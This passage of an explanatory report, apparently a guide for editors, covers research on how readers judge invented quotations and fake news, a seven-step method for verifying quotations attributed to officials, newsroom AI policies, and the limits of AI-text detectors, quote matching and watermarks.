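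Readers made more mistakes of this kind with text. Only 32% accepted the transcript of one real Biden speech as real, and only 35% accepted another, while 68% accepted an invented Trump speech. Acceptance of the two Biden speeches rose to 62% and 52% among people who saw the full videos, so sound and pictures can help people recognize real speeches as well as fake ones. Groh and colleagues deliberately included real speeches that clashed with the public's idea of the president's views, but it isn't clear from the preprint whether these two were among them.

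An out-of-character remark is often the most newsworthy thing an official says. Suppose Orla Tennick, the invented fisheries minister, has defended fishing quotas for ten years and then admits in an interview that they failed. Readers who judge quotations by whether they sound like the speaker would doubt the admission but accept an invented quotation in which she defended the quotas again.

### The same scandal in different formats

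In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger found that a false statement was no more convincing in text than on video, even though text gives readers fewer clues to judge it by. In autumn 2020 they showed Americans a social media feed of real stories about candidates in the Democratic primary. Some participants also saw invented material about Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of those candidates, as video, audio or text.

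The study had 5,724 respondents. The blog summary *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* reports that the share deceived was 42% for video, 44% for audio and 42% for text. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, an announcement from Lucas's university, Washington University in St. Louis, gives a similar overall figure of more than 40%. People were more likely to dismiss a scandal if it harmed their own party.

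The task may partly explain why these results differ from Groh and colleagues'. Barari and colleagues' main experiment measured whether people believed in a scandal, and its text version was a headline about the scandal. Groh and colleagues asked people to judge a politician's supposed words. But Barari and colleagues also tested whether people could tell real clips from fake ones, and according to Groh and colleagues, that test showed no difference between formats either. It used only 15 videos, some of them satirical, so a few unusual clips could have had a large effect on the result. For printed quotations, the more important finding is that about two in five people believed the invented scandal after only reading a headline about it.

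Later experiments have looked more at the damage false stories do than at whether people detect them. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish study of deepfakes made by an undergraduate. The videos made people less willing to vote for the targeted politicians, but were not consistently more effective than the same misinformation in text. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), however, which had 2,085 participants, fake videos that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially harmed reputations, while text-only fakes did not.

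These results can be compatible with Barari and colleagues', because whether people believe a fake is a separate question from whether it does damage. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports an experiment in which deepfakes lowered support for politicians even among viewers who realised that they were fake.

### Who passes false news on

Whether people believe a claim also poorly predicts whether they will share it. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) gave 988 Americans 20 false claims about COVID-19, ten written by people and ten written by GPT-4 in 2023.

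| | Human-written claims | GPT-4's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Rated accurate | 49.6% | 36.3% |
| Would share | 11.6% | 11.9% |

Participants believed the human-written claims more often but were about equally willing to share both kinds. The correlation between how accurate they found a claim and whether they would share it was only 0.16. If the same is true of quotations, an invented one could spread widely even if most readers doubted it.

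The gap in belief is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 can deceive. The human-written claims came from fact-checking sites and an earlier study, so many had presumably spread far enough for someone to debunk them. GPT-4's claims had not been selected this way. Bashardoust and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people found false posts by GPT-3, an older model, *more* accurate than false posts by humans.

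The claims were short, and most were not attributed to anyone. One of the few that mentioned a public body was the false, human-written claim that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency had proposed martial law. The experiment also measured what people said they would share, which may differ from what they share on a real social network.

### Journalists, and one false quote in a true story

Groh, Herbold, Hameleers, Bashardoust and their colleagues all tested members of the public, so their results may not apply to journalists. A political reporter knows far more about what a minister has said before, which should help in spotting a crude fake. The same knowledge could make a good fake more convincing, because the reporter would recognise the minister's usual position in it.

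The experiments also differ from the most common situation in a newsroom, where a single invented quotation appears in an otherwise accurate article. Groh and colleagues' participants judged complete short speeches, and Herbold and colleagues' raters read answers of up to about 200 words. A newspaper quotation is often a single sentence, so readers have less to judge, and the accurate reporting around it makes it look more trustworthy. The PropaNews articles were closer to the newsroom case, but the crowdworkers rated the plausibility of each article as a whole.

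A simple, direct test would be to print a true article with either the official's real words or an invented sentence of the same length, and ask readers of each version what they thought of it. If a current language model wrote the invented sentence, I would expect readers to do no better than they did on Groh and colleagues' transcripts.

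## How to check a quotation attributed to an official

People can't reliably tell from the words alone whether an official said them, so an editor has to look for other evidence. The check has seven steps. The first few come before making phone calls and watching hours of video because they often take only minutes and can settle the question.

In an invented example, an editor receives a story that quotes the fisheries minister, Orla Tennick, as telling parliament on Tuesday, "The harbour will stay closed until the breakwater is safe."

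### 1. Ask where the quotation came from

The editor's first question to the reporter should be who heard or read the words, and where. The answer determines which records are worth searching. If the reporter was in the chamber, there should be notes to compare with the official transcript. If the words came from a press release, the ministry's website probably has it. If they came from another newspaper, the editor needs to find out where that newspaper got them, and keep tracing them back to somebody who was present or a document that the official issued.

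A quotation that has passed through an AI tool at any point, including in a summary, a translation or an answer with links, counts as unsourced until someone traces it to a source. In 2023, Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* similarly told Associated Press staff to treat the output of such tools as "unvetted source material". Transcription is the least serious case because the reporter can usually check the quotation against the recording.

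This step can fail because people forget where their words came from, or never knew. The Ars Technica reporter who misquoted Scott Shambaugh had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of a blog for the blog itself. Reporters can reduce the risk by keeping an AI tool's output in a separate file from their notes, but they can't tell whether a press officer or another newspaper used such a tool earlier.

An unusually well-documented check concerns a businessman, not an official. *Jeff Bezos Did NOT Say Water Should Be Prioritized For Data Centers* (2026), by the American fact-checking site Lead Stories, examined an Instagram post claiming that Amazon's founder had put data centres' need for water ahead of people's. The post included the fabricated quotation "Humans won't evolve humanity. AI will." Lead Stories traced it to an account that described itself as satirical but had a profile picture imitating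 the BBC's logo. At least one news website had taken the claim seriously.

The fact-checkers were right to continue, because a joke account can repeat a real remark. The earliest copy that anyone finds may also not be the first. The fabricated Albanese insult, for instance, seems to have circulated months before it appeared on the page that AAP investigated.

### 2. Search for the words

The first step is to search for the whole sentence inside quotation marks, so that the search engine looks for that exact wording. This takes seconds and may lead to a transcript, but it fails if a single word is different. The next search should therefore use a distinctive fragment of four or five words. In Tennick's sentence, "until the breakwater is safe" is a better choice than "will stay closed", which could come from a story about any road or school.

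Searching for even a fragment of a quotation won't find the original if the wording has been paraphrased. When Perplexity turned Sharon Graham's "savage pay cuts" into "drastic pay reductions", it changed the words that someone would have searched for. The remedy is to search for the subject as well, using names, numbers and plain nouns. Lead Stories searched the transcript of a talk by Bezos for five phrases from the Instagram post and found none. It also checked the transcript for the word "water" and found three uses, all in other contexts.

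If the official spoke another language, an English search will mostly find copies of one English translation. The editor should search in the original language, with help from someone who reads it. Translating the English sentence back and searching for the result as an exact phrase rarely works, because the result is unlikely to match the official's original words. Reuters warns its reporters against printing such back-translations for the same reason. Names, dates and figures are better search terms, because translation changes them much less than it changes phrasing.

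When a search does find the words, the editor has to look at who published them. Elmas found Facebook pages that copied one another, including Pacific Ledger and Veridox Press. Several copies of an invented quotation are no better evidence than one. Reporters who attended the same speech usually choose different sentences and describe the event in their own words, so identical articles suggest a single origin. That origin may be a genuine news agency report, in which case the editor should find the report and check it.

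A familiar publication name is also weaker evidence than it used to be. *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*, published in November 2026 by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, summarises an investigation by the site Futurism into a company that had bought dozens of legitimate news publications. The company filled them with thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas, many with made-up credentials. Some articles had contradictions that suggested unedited AI writing. A search engine would show a quotation from one of these sites under the name of a once-legitimate publication.

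Asking a chatbot whether the quotation is real is also unreliable. The question contains the quotation, so the model may repeat the words with an invented date attached. A chatbot that searches the web can find the same copies that mislead people. Even with the right source, it can get the answer wrong. Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy* describes a BBC study in which journalists gave four assistants 100 BBC stories and asked questions about them. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% contained factual mistakes. Those assistants are now old, and current ones may do better, but it is still more sensible to ask a chatbot for places to look and then open them.

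### 3. Find the primary record

The editor is looking for the primary record, which contains the speaker's own words. This is the video or official transcript for a speech in parliament, the press release for a written statement, and the official's own account for a post. The editor should reach these pages from the institution's home page, because a link in a suspicious story may lead to a copy of the real site.

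Each kind of record can mislead. Official transcripts of debates often leave out repetitions and correct slips, so they may not settle a dispute about one word. Automatic captions get names wrong and can drop a short word such as "not". Officials delete posts, and a clip may start just after the sentence that changes its meaning. The best evidence of what somebody said aloud is a complete recording from the organiser or a news agency, but it takes the longest to check.

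Lead Stories checked the quotation against a talk that Bezos gave at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, the day before the post appeared. The fact-checkers searched the automatic transcript, then watched all 49 minutes of the Associated Press recording in case the transcript had missed anything. They also searched news reports and a 2020 book of Bezos's writings. These searches can't prove that Bezos never said the words in private, and Lead Stories claims only that it found no record of them in any public source.

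As the false Poilievre quotation showed, a link to a primary record is worth nothing until someone opens it and finds the words there.

Many genuine quotations leave no public record. Tennick might answer one reporter's question on the harbour wall, or speak at a village meeting that nobody films. The primary record is then the reporter's notes or recording, which the editor should ask to see or hear. Notes made that day are better evidence than notes written from memory after the editor asks. Someone else who was present may also remember the remark, though probably not its exact wording.

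### 4. Check that the occasion existed

If the story says when and where the official spoke, the editor can check whether the event took place. Parliaments, courts and conferences publish their schedules, so this often takes only a few minutes.

Elmas used this method on the story about Pauline Hanson questioning Penny Wong's department at Senate Estimates. The post gave many circumstantial details, including documents about overseas grants and consultancy payments, and at least seven other pages carried nearly the same text. The official transcripts list no hearings that month, so there was no need to check each detail separately, which would have taken days.

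Confirming that an event took place is only weak evidence that the official said the quoted words there. The post about Bezos placed his remarks at "a recent tech symposium", and a reader who searched for one would have found VivaTech, a real event. A forger can deliberately choose a real event, and a vague description gives an editor nothing to check.

A missing event doesn't prove that the words are invented, either. A careless reporter or an AI tool may have attached a real remark to the wrong hearing. If parliament did not sit on Tuesday, the editor should look at Monday and Wednesday before deciding that Tennick's quotation is fabricated.

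### 5. Ask the official's office

CJ Baker, who exposed the invented quotations in the *Cody Enterprise*, called the Wyoming governor's office and the agencies whose staff the paper had quoted. An office can sometimes confirm a remark that left no public record, and only the office can say whether the official approved a written statement. The editor should send the exact words, with the supposed date and place, and ask the office to confirm or deny the quotation and provide the recording or text. The editor should get the phone number from the office's own website.

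The most useful answers include details a reporter can check, which a bare denial does not. The governor's spokesperson, for example, told Hanson which news release the genuine half of one quotation came from.

An official's office may deny words that the official really said. The press officer may not have been there, the official may have forgotten, or the remark may have caused trouble since. If a complete recording contains the words, the editor should print them and report the denial. If the only record is the reporter's notes, the editor has to weigh the reporter's account against the office's, and may want a second witness.

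Offices can also make the opposite mistake and confirm words the official never said. Some of the people the *Enterprise* misquoted thought the quotations sounded like them. A busy press officer who receives a harmless sentence about a breakwater might reply that it's fine to use. The newspaper could then print the sentence as a statement approved that day, but it would still be false to write that Tennick said it to parliament on Tuesday.

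A failure to reply is not evidence either way. Small offices miss emails, and press officers often ignore questions they find trivial.

### 6. Compare the wording, speaker, date and context

Finding a record that resembles the quotation isn't the end of the check. The editor still has to compare the two word by word and read the passages before and after. Software can do part of the matching. These are four invented results for Tennick's sentence:

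| What differs | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The harbour will stay closed until engineers say the breakwater is safe." | Altered quotation: she left the decision to the engineers |
| Speaker | Aldo Wrenfield, who runs the port authority, said it | Misattributed quotation |
| Date | Tennick said it in March, after an earlier storm | Her own words, but not about this closure |
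| Context | Tennick was reading out a letter from the port authority, which she went on to reject | Genuine words, used to give the opposite of her view |

People mostly check the wording because it is the easiest thing to compare. The error in the last row is harder to notice because every word in the quotation matches the transcript. An omission can be similarly misleading, as when *Berlingske* left out the economic council's reservation about its own estimates.

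This step fails when the checker already knows what the sentence is supposed to say and sees those words in the record even though they aren't there. It helps if one person reads the record aloud while another follows the draft.

### 7. Print it, paraphrase it or drop it

The editor can print the quotation if the record contains the words and the story describes the speaker, date and context correctly. If the record shows what the official meant but not the exact wording, the editor should paraphrase and say where the information came from. Reuters similarly recommends fewer quotations and more reported speech for interviews that exist only in translation.

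If nobody can find any evidence that Tennick said anything like this, the sentence should be cut, even if it is paraphrased. Barrett likewise told AP staff not to use material if they had any doubt about its authenticity. Dropping a quotation usually does a story little harm, because it rarely changes the facts.

Whatever the decision, the editor should keep a copy of each page, the timestamp of the words in the recording, and a note of who answered the phone and when. Pages change or disappear, and a complaint may arrive long after publication. Lead Stories, whose check appeared nearly four months after the Instagram post, saved copies of the post, the account's description of itself, the video and its own search results.

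### What a failed search proves

An editor who searches for a quotation and finds nothing has some evidence that it is false. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was and where the quotation came from.

In this illustration, an AI tool produces 1,000 quotations, 12% of which are false. That figure is borrowed from the EBU and BBC's evaluation of assistants' answers, while the search rates are made up. A good search finds 95% of the real quotations and a weak search finds 60%, and either one wrongly confirms 2% of the false ones.

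| | Good search | Weak search |
|---|---|---|
| Real and found | 836 | 528 |
| Real but not found | 44 | 352 |
| False and not found | 118 | 118 |
| False but apparently confirmed | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that a quotation is false if the search fails | 73% | 25% |
| Chance that a quotation is false if the search succeeds | 0.3% | 0.5% |

For the good search, the calculation is

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{0.12 \times 0.98}{0.12 \times 0.98 + 0.88 \times 0.05} \approx 0.73$$

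The good search might apply to speeches in a parliament that publishes everything its members say, while the weak one is closer to a search for remarks at local events. On these figures, a failed search makes a quotation more likely false than real only if the search finds more than about 87% of real quotations.

Neither result justifies printing the quotation. If the weak search fails, the quotation is probably real, but a newspaper that printed all such quotations would find that one in four was fabricated. A failed good search doesn't justify reporting that the quotation is fabricated, because that accusation would be wrong slightly more than a quarter of the time.

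The origin of a quotation matters as much as the search. Suppose the quotation came from a colleague who was in the room, and only 1% of such quotations are false. If the good search fails to find it, the chance that it is false is only about 17%. If the weak search fails, the chance is about 2%. An editor who doesn't ask where a quotation came from can't know which of these figures applies.

Copies of a false quotation on other websites can make a search seem to confirm it. If an editor counts any website as confirmation, the search might wrongly confirm 30% of the false quotations instead of 2%. The chance that a "confirmed" quotation is false would then rise from 0.3% to about 4%, even with the good search.

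A denial from the official's office is evidence that a quotation is false, but perhaps weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a weak search has found no record of the quotation, leaving a 25% chance that it is false. If offices deny 95% of false quotations and 10% of real ones, a denial would raise that chance to 76%. However, real remarks that left no record are the safest to deny. If offices deny 30% of those, a denial would raise the chance to only about 51%.

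### What newsrooms' rules require

Several large news organisations forbid AI from writing their journalism. In an interview with the EBU (2025), the BBC described internal guidance against using generative AI directly to create news, current affairs or factual content. *The New York Times* does not let its staff use AI to draft or significantly revise an article, according to eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge*. The German news agency dpa (2026) is open to using more AI but does not let AI generate its reporting on its own.

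However, many invented quotations come from AI research and summaries rather than AI drafting, and the same organisations often permit those uses. The BBC considered summaries and reformatting promising uses. The *Times* recommended AI for summarising research papers and analysing internal documents. Under guidelines that the Associated Press revised in July 2026, its journalists may use AI for early research, translation, transcription and document summaries, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). The editor-in-chief of the British agency PA Media says AI does transcription and archive retrieval there, among other tasks (Tobitt, 2026, *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing ‘red line’*).

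Protection against false quotations therefore depends on the checks that follow. Under the AP's guidelines, journalists must review everything an AI tool produces and may not use AI as a replacement for verifying sources. The agency's older statement of values, which Poynter reproduced, sets the standard: "Quotations must be accurate, and precise." At dpa, a person must always make the final review. Reuters promised "rigorous oversight by newsroom editors" in a framework whose motto was "Be skeptical and verify", according to The Baron's *AI at Reuters* (2023). The editors called it preliminary and expected to update it regularly. Gupta (2025), in *From lab to newsroom*, still describes editorial oversight as central to the agency's approach.

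A human reviewer catches an invented quotation only by checking the primary record. A reviewer who reads only the article has to judge whether the words sound right, which people do badly. A more useful rule would be that a named journalist must see or hear the words in the primary record before they go inside quotation marks. That would cover errors from AI summaries, hurried transcription and carelessness, without anyone having to establish the cause.

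The record of what an official said matters even when a competent person edits a translated quotation. AP's *Updates to generative AI standards* describes an experiment in which an AI model translates the agency's English stories into Spanish and a Spanish-language staff member edits them. If an AP reporter translated a Mexican minister's Spanish remarks into English and the model translated them back, the resulting quotation would probably differ from what the minister said. An editor who had only the English story could correct the Spanish but couldn't restore the original wording.

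The *Times* has the strictest rules for its freelancers. *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, by Pugliese, reprints the paper's May 2026 message in full. The message bans submitting anything that AI has generated or modified, or that freelancers have entered into a generative AI tool. Freelancers may use such tools for high-level brainstorming if they don't enter their material, and may use them with written permission to report on the tools themselves. The ban on entering material seems to rule out asking a tool to compare a draft with a transcript, which could catch mistakes but could also introduce them.

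According to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026), New York Times staff have separate guidelines from freelancers and a set of approved tools. One argument for the difference is that the paper can train its staff and choose their software but can't see how a freelancer works. But the false Poilievre quotation came from a staff member's search for his remarks. A ban on AI drafting doesn't cover that kind of search, though the paper's rule about vetting facts does.

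In Britain, a newspaper can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. Steigenberger explains in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that the code used by IPSO, a press regulator, applies to all published content, whatever tools journalists used to create it. The code's first clause requires care over accuracy.

Any comparison of these rules will soon be out of date. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a research review by a centre that studies news and technology, warns that newsrooms change their policies faster than studies appear, and that the policies lag behind the technology.

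### Who pays for the checking

Lead Stories spent at least 49 minutes checking one quotation, not counting the time spent on searches and saving copies. Few newspapers could do that for everything they print, and a small one may have only the story's writer to do the checking.

Asking first where each quotation came from saves most of the checking time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small newspaper prints 90 quotations from officials a week. If reporters heard 80 of them in person or copied them from official documents, checking those against the notes or documents might take two minutes each. Tracing the other ten might take half an hour each, for a total of 7 hours and 40 minutes. If nobody had recorded where any of the quotations came from, all 90 would need tracing, which would take 45 hours.

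The easiest improvement is for reporters to write down the source when they first use a quotation. Noting "parliament video, 14:20" takes a few seconds, but without that note an editor may have to watch the whole debate to find the sentence. A small newspaper can also use fewer quotations, since a paraphrase from a reliable document is quicker to check and often clearer.

Formal AI rules are less common in newsrooms with fewer resources, according to Media Helping Media's *How newsrooms are applying AI rules*. That page is partly an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters Institute report, so the report is the safer source for this finding. The *Enterprise*, which had no AI policy when it hired Aaron Pelczar, fits the pattern. Writing a policy needn't take long, because the Poynter Institute, a journalism training organisation, offers a template that newsrooms can adapt.

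When a newspaper doesn't check a quotation, other people have to. In Wyoming, Baker investigated a competitor's articles, and the governor's staff and several agencies had to search for the source of words they had never issued. The *Enterprise*'s editor then had to go through two months of Pelczar's stories and contact the people in them, which was probably more work than checking each quotation before publication would have been.

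Freelancers often check quotations on unpaid time, because a publication that pays by the article doesn't pay extra for an hour spent watching a committee hearing. Pugliese complains that the *Times* holds freelancers to the same restrictions as its staff but pays them very little. The paper's AI restrictions are in fact tighter for freelancers, who also can't use its approved tools. An editor who wants freelancers' quotations properly checked should either pay for the time or give the checking to someone on staff.

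## What detection software and content labels can show

Editors may want software to trace quotations because doing it by hand is slow. Some tools estimate whether a machine wrote a text, and others estimate whether an article resembles known false news. A third kind searches for the quoted words in a record of what the person said, and only this search gives direct evidence of whether a quotation is genuine.

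### How detectors recognise machine-written text

Many detectors use perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Models write by choosing likely tokens, so their text tends to have lower perplexity than human text. The detector labels a passage machine-written if its perplexity is below a threshold.

Some subjects are more predictable than others, whoever writes about them. DetectGPT, a well-known detector, allows for this by making many small changes to a passage $x$ and comparing the passage with the changed versions $\tilde{x}_1$ to $\tilde{x}_k$:

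$$d(x) = \log P(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(\tilde{x}_j)$$

A model's own text is usually close to the most probable wording, so most changes make it less probable and $d$ is high. Changes usually lower the probability of human text less. Other detectors, such as versions of RoBERTa, are classifiers trained on labelled examples to tell the two apart.

### Why a quotation is too short

A perplexity score is an average over tokens, and averages over few tokens vary a lot. If the tokens were independent, the spread of scores for human text would shrink with the square root of its length. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of human passages of $N$ tokens. For human passages of $n$ tokens, the false alarm rate is then

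$$1 - \Phi\left(2.33\sqrt{n/N}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Orla Tennick's invented sentence, "The harbour will stay closed until the breakwater is safe," might come to 12 tokens. With a threshold set on passages of 300 tokens, the false alarm rate at that length would be about 32%.

Real tokens depend on one another, and *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) corrects for this in a fuller version of this calculation. The average score can also shift as texts get shorter. If it does, the detector may raise fewer false alarms but miss more machine-written text.

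Detectors show the same weakness in tests on real text. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut student essays of about 300 words to as few as 50, and all the detectors it tested performed worse. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the machine-written texts that the detector missed were most often 14 words long, and the human texts that it wrongly flagged were most often 34 words long. Many quotations in news reports are about that long.

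*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports more encouraging results for detectors that use a language model's internal activity. They reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 (0.5 is chance) on passages of only 125 characters, about 20 words, and 0.82 on passages of 50 characters, slightly shorter than Tennick's sentence. But the researchers trained a separate detector for each length and used only scientific writing, whereas an editor has to judge a politician's remark with whatever detector is available.

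### What false alarms cost

*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) measured false alarms on short passages in Kazakh. A detector at its default threshold flagged 26.9% of human-written 50-word excerpts. Setting the threshold separately for each length cut this to 1.5%, and the detector still caught 79.4% of the machine-written excerpts.

Of 1,000 human-written quotations of that length, the detector would wrongly flag about 269 at the default threshold and 15 at the adjusted one. At half an hour per quotation, a newspaper would need about 134 hours to trace the first group and 7.5 hours to trace the second. An editor who buys a detector should ask for its error rate on text as short as a quotation, since the advertised rate probably applies to whole articles.

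An editor who accepts a detector's result without tracing the quotation may accuse an honest reporter, or report that a real statement is fake. The risk is higher for non-native speakers, because detectors are known to flag their writing, as *How Short Is Too Short?* notes. The paper proposes that detectors return "not enough text" when a passage is too short to judge reliably, which would usually be the right result for a single quotation.

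### Correct results that mislead

Even a detector that never made a mistake couldn't show whether a quotation was real. Suppose Tennick's press officer asks a chatbot for two sentences about the harbour, and Tennick reads and approves them for release. The detector would correctly label the statement machine-written, but the quotation is genuine because she approved the words. If a boat owner angry about the closure makes up an insult and posts it under Tennick's name, the detector would correctly label it human-written, even though the quotation is fabricated.

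Machine-written statements that officials have approved are the more common problem. City officials in Washington state already draft letters and press releases with ChatGPT, so a newsroom that treated all machine-written statements as fake would reject a growing number of genuine ones.

### Programs that look for false news

False-news detectors judge a whole article, often by asking a language model whether it is fake. Wang and colleagues tested several models this way on the articles in *Many Ways to Be Fake*. The table shows the share of fakes that three of the models caught in the half of the collection where a model had revised each article in one to three rounds.

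| Kind of fake article | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built around a false claim | 95% | 88% | 29% |
| Invented outright from a topic | 92% | 67% | 10% |
| True claim in an invented context | 78% | 56% | 2% |
| Imitation of an existing report | 75% | 64% | 12% |
| Small change to a true fact | 66% | 52% | 2% |
| True claim with the wrong context | 66% | 47% | 2% |

Fakes that mix truth and falsehood are the hardest to detect. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, missed about a third of the articles in which only a small detail was wrong. It also did relatively poorly on politics and policy, the subject on which newspapers most often quote officials.

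Every article in the collection is fake, so these figures don't measure how often a model would flag a true report as fake. A program that called everything fake would score 100%. GPT-4o may have scored 2% partly because it rarely calls anything fake.

Wang and colleagues say extra reasoning improved the results, but their figures support this only for Gemini 3 Flash. With more reasoning, GPT-5.1 got better at three of the six kinds of fake and worse at the other three.

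Detectors caught false articles more easily when the model added invented authorities than when it added true facts or made the style more journalistic, but this doesn't show that they are good at spotting invented quotations. Each article was already false before the model added the authority, and the detectors seem to have used only the text, without tracing quotations to a source. An accurate report with one invented sentence from a minister is probably closer to the articles in the "small change" row.

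### Programs that check the facts

Huang and colleagues built *VEX-Bench* to measure how hard a fake is to check, not to test detectors of machine-written text. A language model rated 5,880 articles on qualities such as how authoritative their sources looked and how much work it would take to verify them. Separately, a fact-checking agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for the claims and names in the articles.

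The researchers produced the articles with seven techniques. For articles that a model had made up from a topic, the agent found support for 10% to 53% of the claims, depending on the technique. For true articles that a model had rewritten to mislead, it found support for 25% to 83%. A program that checks one claim at a time could find support for most of the claims in a rewritten article and still miss what makes it misleading.

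Articles that named more real people and institutions looked more authoritative, but how authoritative an article looked had almost no relation to whether its claims were supported.

The agent also could not check some claims that cited real government agencies, because doing so would have required an expert or unpublished data. Invented authorities can thus make an article easier to recognise as fake, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, but harder to disprove. An editor who suspects a quotation from a junior official at a real ministry may find no trace of the official online, but the same would be true of many real junior officials.

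Checking an article cost between 4 and 169 times as much as writing it, depending on the model. The ratio was highest for Grok-4.1-Fast, which wrote an article for 0.13 US cents that cost 21.6 cents to check. Web searches accounted for about two-thirds of the average checking cost.

### Matching a quotation to a record

Quote matching automates part of what an editor does by hand. The program first has to find the quotation and its speaker. To do this, it has to label the quoted words, whether the quotation is direct or indirect, the source, and any title the source holds, as the scheme in *FactAppeal* (2025) does. The program then retrieves transcripts, press releases and posts that might contain the words, and compares them with the quotation.

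The simplest way to check a quotation is to search the source for an identical string of characters, but this is too strict. *GRACE* (2026), a project on Canadian law, found that a language model often joined two genuine excerpts from a statute and left out the text between them. A plain string search would have classed these quotations as fabricated. The project therefore used a series of looser tests, which ignored spacing and formatting, then punctuation, and finally accepted separate fragments if each appeared word for word in the statute.

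Matching a quotation against its source works better for statutes than for politicians' remarks. If a newspaper joins two halves of a minister's answer and drops the condition between them, both halves match the original but the quotation is misleading. A matching program should show the editor what the newspaper left out.

Another approach measures how many words two passages share. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which checks quotations from research papers, uses the ratio $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of matching tokens and $T$ is the combined length of the two passages. It accepts a quotation when a confidence score is above 0.6. The table applies the ratio to an invented record in which Tennick says, "The harbour will stay closed until engineers say the breakwater is safe." Each word counts as one token.

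| Printed quotation | What changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "The harbour will not stay closed until engineers say the breakwater is safe." | An added "not" reverses the meaning | 0.96 |
| "The harbour will stay closed until the breakwater is safe." | The engineers are missing | 0.91 |
| "The port won't reopen before engineers have approved the sea wall." | Similar meaning, different words | 0.26 |

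The worst error gets the highest score, and the paraphrase gets the lowest. If a program reported only "not found" for the paraphrase, the editor might think that Tennick had said nothing like it.

Software that compares meanings can help trace a paraphrased quotation to its source. A language model can represent each sentence as a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. The program then retrieves the sentences whose lists are closest to the quotation's. This also works across languages, where matching strings is useless. But the program can only find the passage that a quotation came from. A person still has to decide whether the translation is fair, or whether the newspaper should have removed the quotation marks.

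### When the record is missing

A matching program can search only the records it has. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) looked for about 5.2 million quotations about plants and animals in the database they were supposed to come from, and found 93.5% of them word for word. That figure excludes a group of quotations whose source text was never stored in the part of the database the program searched, so they could fail the check even if they were genuine.

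The automatic lookup in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) had the same problem with academic references. It agreed with human checkers on only 46% of a sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish a work that didn't exist from one its sources didn't cover. The researchers added a language model with web search to review the references that the lookup had failed to confirm. They accepted the confirmed references without review, which also proved unreliable.

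False matches are common when the text is short. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) checked whether numbers in papers by AI research agents came from the sources those papers cited. A simple search for the same number accepted at least 87% of the claims that were wrong or untraceable. A stricter test was correct for 95% of the claims it accepted, but it found only 34% of the traceable ones. A distinctive ten-word sentence is much less likely than a number to match by accident, but a short one such as "We are ready" could match hundreds of speeches.

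Presidents are the easiest officials to check in this way, because their speeches are well archived. The website Quoting POTUS links quotations in news articles to the presidential transcripts they came from. *RA-MTR* (2025) used the site's data, though some of the links to news articles no longer worked. It recovered 10,114 articles and located 2,698 quotations in them by searching for text patterns. A deputy minister's remarks at a village meeting would probably not be in any such collection.

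None of these tests used invented statements by officials, so the error rate of quote matching for detecting them is unknown. A match is still the most useful result any of these tools can give, because the editor can open the record and read the words.

### Signatures and watermarks

Some AI companies now mark what their models produce. One method uses C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from. The software attaches a cryptographically signed note to the file, and anyone with a suitable program can read it. Camera manufacturers use the same standard, so a signed note can also help an editor confirm where a recording of a speech came from.

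The other kind is a watermark in the text itself. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method used for its Claude models. When several words would do equally well, a model normally picks one using a random number. With a watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers see nothing unusual, but someone with the key can test whether the words match its pattern more often than they would by chance.

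Suppose, as a simplification, that unmarked text matches the pattern in half of such choices and marked text in 70%. A long marked passage with 100 free choices would then have about 70 matches. Only about one in 25,000 unmarked passages with 100 free choices would have that many by chance. A one-sentence quotation might contain five free choices, and one in 32 unmarked quotations of that kind would match on all five by chance. Names, dates and figures help even less, because a model can't replace them with equally good alternatives.

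When a newspaper copies a sentence from a press release, the file's signature is lost because plain text can't carry it. The watermark survives copying, but one sentence usually contains too little of it to detect. Images are more likely to keep both marks. People normally share the whole file, which can keep its signature, and an image has enough pixels to hold a watermark. AAP found a watermark in the picture of Peta Credlin and Murray Watt even though it had been circulating on Facebook. However, re-saving an image file or taking a screenshot can remove the signature, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

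A European code of practice that AI companies can sign requires watermarks only in text of more than 200 tokens, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) puts this at roughly 150 words. Almost every quotation in a news report is shorter than that.

A newsroom can still test the whole press release. The code guarantees media organisations and fact-checkers free access to detection tools, and Anthropic offers them its own in a private preview. But each company's key detects only that company's watermark, so a negative result doesn't rule out that another company's model wrote the text. Companies that sign the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection tools work together.

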